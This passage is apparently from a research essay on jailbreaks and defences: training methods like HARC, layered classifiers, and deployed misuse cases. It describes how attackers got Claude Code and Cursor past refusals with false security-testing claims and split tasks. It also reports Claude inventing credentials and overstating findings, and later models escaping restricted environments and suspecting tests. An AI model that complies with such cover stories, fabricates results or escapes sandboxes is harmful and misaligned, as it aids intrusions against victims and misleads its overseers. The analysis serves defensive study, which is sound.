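where m is the target strength. If m is 0.5, a request with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. For harmless requests the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both signals down. The method applies the same losses to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that harm recognised late can still lead to a refusal. Two further terms teach explicit refusals and keep replies to harmless requests close to the original model's.

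The table compares HARC with other training methods. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful and harmless prompts. DPO trains on preferences between replies. Circuit breakers and RepBend alter the hidden states of harmful requests more broadly. Attack success is the mean over four attacks. The last two columns give refusals on XSTest and CoCoNot, the study's other over-refusal benchmark.

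| Model | Training | Attack success | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
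| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 32.4% | 16.5% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Circuit breakers | 50.9% | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RepBend | 1.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

On Qwen, RepBend had the lowest attack success but refused every harmless request in both benchmarks, which is why the last two columns are necessary. HARC cut attack success by more than three quarters on both models and reduced refusals on XSTest, while the average score on tests of general ability hardly changed.

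On Llama, HARC reduced the success rate of persuasion from 65.5% to 1.0% and of PAIR from 47.0% to 6.0%, but that of CodeAttack only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The training strengthens signals that are already there, and CodeAttack prompts had shown little of either signal before the reply. If HARC works by repairing the link between recognising harm and refusing, it should help little when the model hasn't recognised the harm.

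However, SFT on the same prompts brought persuasion down to 3.7% and PAIR to 4.7% on Llama, so more refusal examples were enough for those attacks. Over-refusal is a stronger reason to repair the link, since SFT more than doubled it on XSTest. But unlike SFT, HARC also has the term that keeps harmless replies close to the original model's, which could account for part of the difference.

The study did not test word substitution. If word substitution resembles CodeAttack in the model's internal representations, HARC would do little to stop it unless training first made disguised requests produce a harm signal. Adding DPO to HARC reduced CodeAttack's success rate to 6.0% on Llama, but raised refusals to 10.0% on XSTest and 19.5% on CoCoNot. Someone with access to the model's weights can also undo HARC with about 160 harmful training examples. The study did not test attackers who knew how the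 defence worked.

### Judging the reply

A filter that reads the model's reply can catch a request disguised with harmless words if the model answers in plain language. But if the reply uses the same substitute words, the filter needs the prompt's list of what those words stand for to understand it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's filters of this kind. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. For comparison, a filter with FrameShield's intended 5% false-alarm rate would stop about 250 of 5,000 harmless conversations. But most ordinary conversations aren't close to a dangerous subject, so keeping refusals low is easier on real traffic than on XSTest, which collects the hard cases.

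That generation of the system used one classifier for the input and another for the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares it with three systems that use an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the reply together. The first uses a single exchange classifier, and the second runs two in sequence. The third, the production version, runs a linear probe on the model's hidden states, then a combination of a probe and an exchange classifier.

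Running a lightweight check first saves most of the compute. If the second stage uses 25% as much compute as the model itself but examines only 4% of exchanges, it adds 1% on average. However, the system stops a harmful exchange only if both stages catch it. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the second confirms 90% of those, the system stops 85.5%.

Anthropic compared the four systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries from human testers, since some systems had received many more queries than others. The production version had the lowest rate and used the least compute, with refusal rates that the paper calls acceptable. The ranking fits the idea that hidden states and text contain partly different evidence of harm. It doesn't show which kinds of disguise the exchange classifier caught, because the rate combines everything the testers tried. The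 refusal rates come from each system's first week in production, so the systems may have faced somewhat different traffic.

OpenAI's safe-completion training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trains the model to make a similar judgement by rewarding answers that are both safe and useful. Suppose detailed instructions earn 10 points for usefulness and lose 30 for harm, a general explanation earns 5 and loses 1, and a bare refusal scores 0. The general explanation scores highest, at 4, whether the user claims to be a novelist, claims to be a researcher or gives no identity.

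If framing works by lowering suspicion, this training should weaken it, because the claimed purpose no longer determines what the model may write. The training should also reduce over-refusal on borderline subjects. Substitution is harder to handle, because the model can limit the harm in its answer only if it recognises what the answer means. A task split across several requests is harder still, because each reply may be safe by itself.

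## Evidence from deployed systems

Attackers have given commercial models false reasons for requests and split up tasks, sometimes doing both. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group directed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

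### False claims of security work

To get past Claude's safety training, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and led Claude to treat the attacks as defensive testing. Their software also divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and Claude received it without the context that would have revealed its purpose.

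Anthropic calls role play the key to getting Claude's help, but it publishes no evidence that separates the effect of this cover story from the effect of splitting the work into smaller tasks. Checking passwords is routine in security work, so Claude might have done some of the tasks without a cover story. The cover story might also have worked for larger, undivided requests. Either could have worked by making Claude less likely to treat the requests as suspicious. Anthropic does not mention any word substitution.

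When Claude complied, its help was not always useful. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. A judge that counted every non-refusal as a success would have missed these failures. The cover story eventually stopped working because monitoring across many requests detected the sustained activity, which Claude had failed to recognise as an attack from the separate jobs.

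Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI* describes a second case, in which a ransomware gang called Aur0ra used the coding assistant Cursor to help break into at least seven companies in 2026. The security firm Gambit Security found 28 chat sessions, from 8 April to 21 May, on a server that the gang had accidentally exposed, and said that the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gang got the agent to carry out hundreds of malicious operations by falsely claiming that the hacking was part of a simulation. The commands that Reuters quotes ask openly for administrator accounts and working passwords.

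Mediasat's *Хакеры использовали ИИ-агента Cursor от SpaceX, чтобы взломать семь компаний* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Reuters story, adds that the agent refused several times on the grounds that requests were malicious or illegal. Each time, the hackers got past the refusal by insisting they were working in a test environment.

This case comes closer than GTG-1002 to comparing the same request with and without a false purpose, but other things changed too. The hackers tried again after the refusal, and repetition alone can succeed. The agent had also helped with earlier steps, and harmful replies earlier in a conversation can make further ones more likely. A researcher with the logs could replay each conversation up to the refusal, then compare the effects of adding the false claim, repeating the request, and insisting without giving a reason.

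The agent's practical effect is also unclear from the logs. Gambit estimated that the hackers worked 30% to 50% faster than they would have by hand, but Reuters could not establish how much the agent's help contributed to the break-ins.

Even someone who truthfully claims to work in security may have a harmful purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group in which one operator had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. A suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion gang claimed to have earned bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) from two companies that it had also broken into and extorted. The report covers both groups' methods and victims, but not what they told Claude about their purpose, so these cases aren't further examples of false framing.

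The same report describes a lone hacktivist who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. The activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. An attacker can therefore steal evidence of identity even when it comes from outside the conversation.

### Which cases become public

These cases show that attackers claim false purposes and that models sometimes act on them, but they don't show how common this is. For another analysis, Anthropic used 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations, so the data doesn't include attackers who escaped both.

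Undetected attackers could considerably distort estimates of how often attackers falsely claim a legitimate purpose. Suppose 100 attackers make such a claim and 100 do not, and the developer detects 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. False claims will appear in 20 of the 80 detected cases, or a quarter, although half of all attackers made them. If the developer searched specifically for suspicious claims of security work, the detected cases could instead overstate how common false claims are.

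Attempts that fail at once are also likely to be missing. If a user gives a false purpose for a request and gives up when Claude refuses, there may be no incident to investigate. Calculating a success rate requires a count of all attempts, and measuring how much the false purpose helped also requires similar attempts without one.

Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. It also sees only how its own models are used. Anthropic suggests in its account of GTG-1002 that the case probably reflects how other leading models behave, but it gives no data on them.

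Unlike the other case, the Cursor case came to light through a gang's mistake and an outside firm. The same kind of false claim appeared in both, so the pattern is less likely to reflect only what Anthropic detects or decides to disclose. However, both cases involved hackers using Claude models, and two cases can't show how often such a claim works.

Word substitution would be especially easy to miss, because investigators may never see an account if its replaced words get past the automated safeguards. The absence of substitution from the GTG-1002 and Cursor reports is therefore only weak evidence that attackers don't use it.

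### Replaced words in human chat

Roblox, a gaming platform used by many children, shows more directly how people reword blocked messages. Its filter replaces unsafe text with hash marks, so an observer can see when it intervenes and what the user writes next. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik et al., 2026) draws on 336 hours of public chat recorded from four games in 2024 and 2025, with about 2 million messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, or about 4%.

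To study evasion, Kaushik and colleagues read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had masked before. Users most often split a blocked message over several lines. Some changed the spelling, rephrased the sentence, used code words or tried variants until one got through. The researchers conclude that users learn from the filter's responses and refine their wording.

This is good evidence that people change their words to get past a filter, but it is only loosely related to safe-word substitution. The code words the team found were mostly abbreviations and shortened forms, and all of them stood for insults or swear words. None was an ordinary word given an unrelated meaning, such as "bridge" for cake.

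The study also can't show how common evasion is, because the team chose users with at least seven masked messages. Whether these users meant to evade the filter is sometimes unclear, since many players are children who misspell and abbreviate words anyway. A variant that appears just after a masked message is better evidence of evasion than an odd spelling by itself. Even then, the team had to infer from the surrounding messages what the hash marks had replaced.

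A chat filter also differs from a model that must refuse, because the filter screens messages between two people. A disguise works if the recipient understands a message that the filter misses. In a jailbreak, the same model receives the message and must refuse it, so decoding a disguised word also gives it a chance to detect the harm. The Roblox results are therefore more relevant to separate input filters, which can miss a request that the model behind them can decode.

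The split messages come closer to exposing a problem that models share. Kaushik and colleagues say these messages succeed because moderation judges them one at a time, much as GTG-1002 relied on Claude seeing each job in isolation. They recommend judging whole conversations, but only for users whose messages the filter has often blocked, because doing so for every user could require too much computing power.

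Longer context would not be enough by itself. The team gave several language models blocks of 50 messages and asked them to find unsafe conversations. The best, gpt-oss-120b, found 71% of the unsafe blocks in the test sample, but only 31% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. A platform that cut off every conversation this model flagged would interrupt more than two harmless conversations for every harmful one.

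### How current models stand

The published summaries for recent Claude models describe the strength of their safeguards mostly in general terms. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic judges the model's cyber safeguards about as robust as those of Claude Fable 5.1 and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The summary of these results gives no attack success rate (ASR) for priming, framing or word substitution.

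That summary also does not state how many attempts testers made. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 1% for 300 failed attempts and 10% for 30. Human testers also adapt their attacks instead of sampling them at random, so even a large n would not show how well a new technique could work.

The extra safeguards used in production matter more because Opus 5.5 itself refuses less. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without them, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, and it refused malicious requests least often. Results from the model alone therefore don't show how easily an attacker could misuse the deployed product.

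Suppose a false purpose gets the model to comply 40% of the time, and the filters miss 5% of the resulting exchanges. The attack then succeeds 2% of the time. But if the false purpose also makes the filters miss half of these exchanges, the success rate rises to 20%. Testing the model and the filters on different attacks would not reveal this increase.

Newer models are not safer on every subject. Compared with Opus 5, Opus 5.5 did better in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. It also gave slightly fewer harmless replies to single requests, and the drop was mainly in requests about illegal substances.

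The closest evidence on priming comes from Claude Sonnet 5, since succeeded by Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better overall than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefills, which are answer openings supplied to the model. A model can therefore improve against misuse overall and still get worse against some kinds of added context. The comparison covers prefills, but not priming sentences or priming combined with safe-word substitution.

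Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

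Both claims could be true if the blocks that disappeared were false alarms, but we can't tell this from the number of blocks. If the older system blocked 1,000 requests and 50 of them were real misuse, a newer system with 450 blocks might catch all 50 or miss every one. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the same harmful requests against both systems.

A block by Fable also differs from a refusal, because an older model then answers the request. Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Whether the user gets harmful help depends on the older model and its safeguards, so a test that counted every block as a failed attack could miss some successes.

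The UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR were among the outside organisations that tested the underlying model before release. Help Net Security mentions their tests in connection with unsafe behaviour by the model itself, such as escaping from a restricted environment. Whether a user can get harmful help with a disguised request is a separate question.

Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that often suspects a test might also be more likely to believe a hacker who claims to be running one. This is conjecture, but developers could check it by giving such models the same false claim and comparing replies that express suspicion with replies that don't.

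Fable's restrictions should make false claims of security work less useful. Its classifiers block penetration testing, in which a security worker tries to break into a system with the owner's permission, so a cover story like GTG-1002's would describe prohibited work. Organisations that need such help can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. Small tasks that look like ordinary programming could still get through, and attackers would have reason to steal verified accounts.
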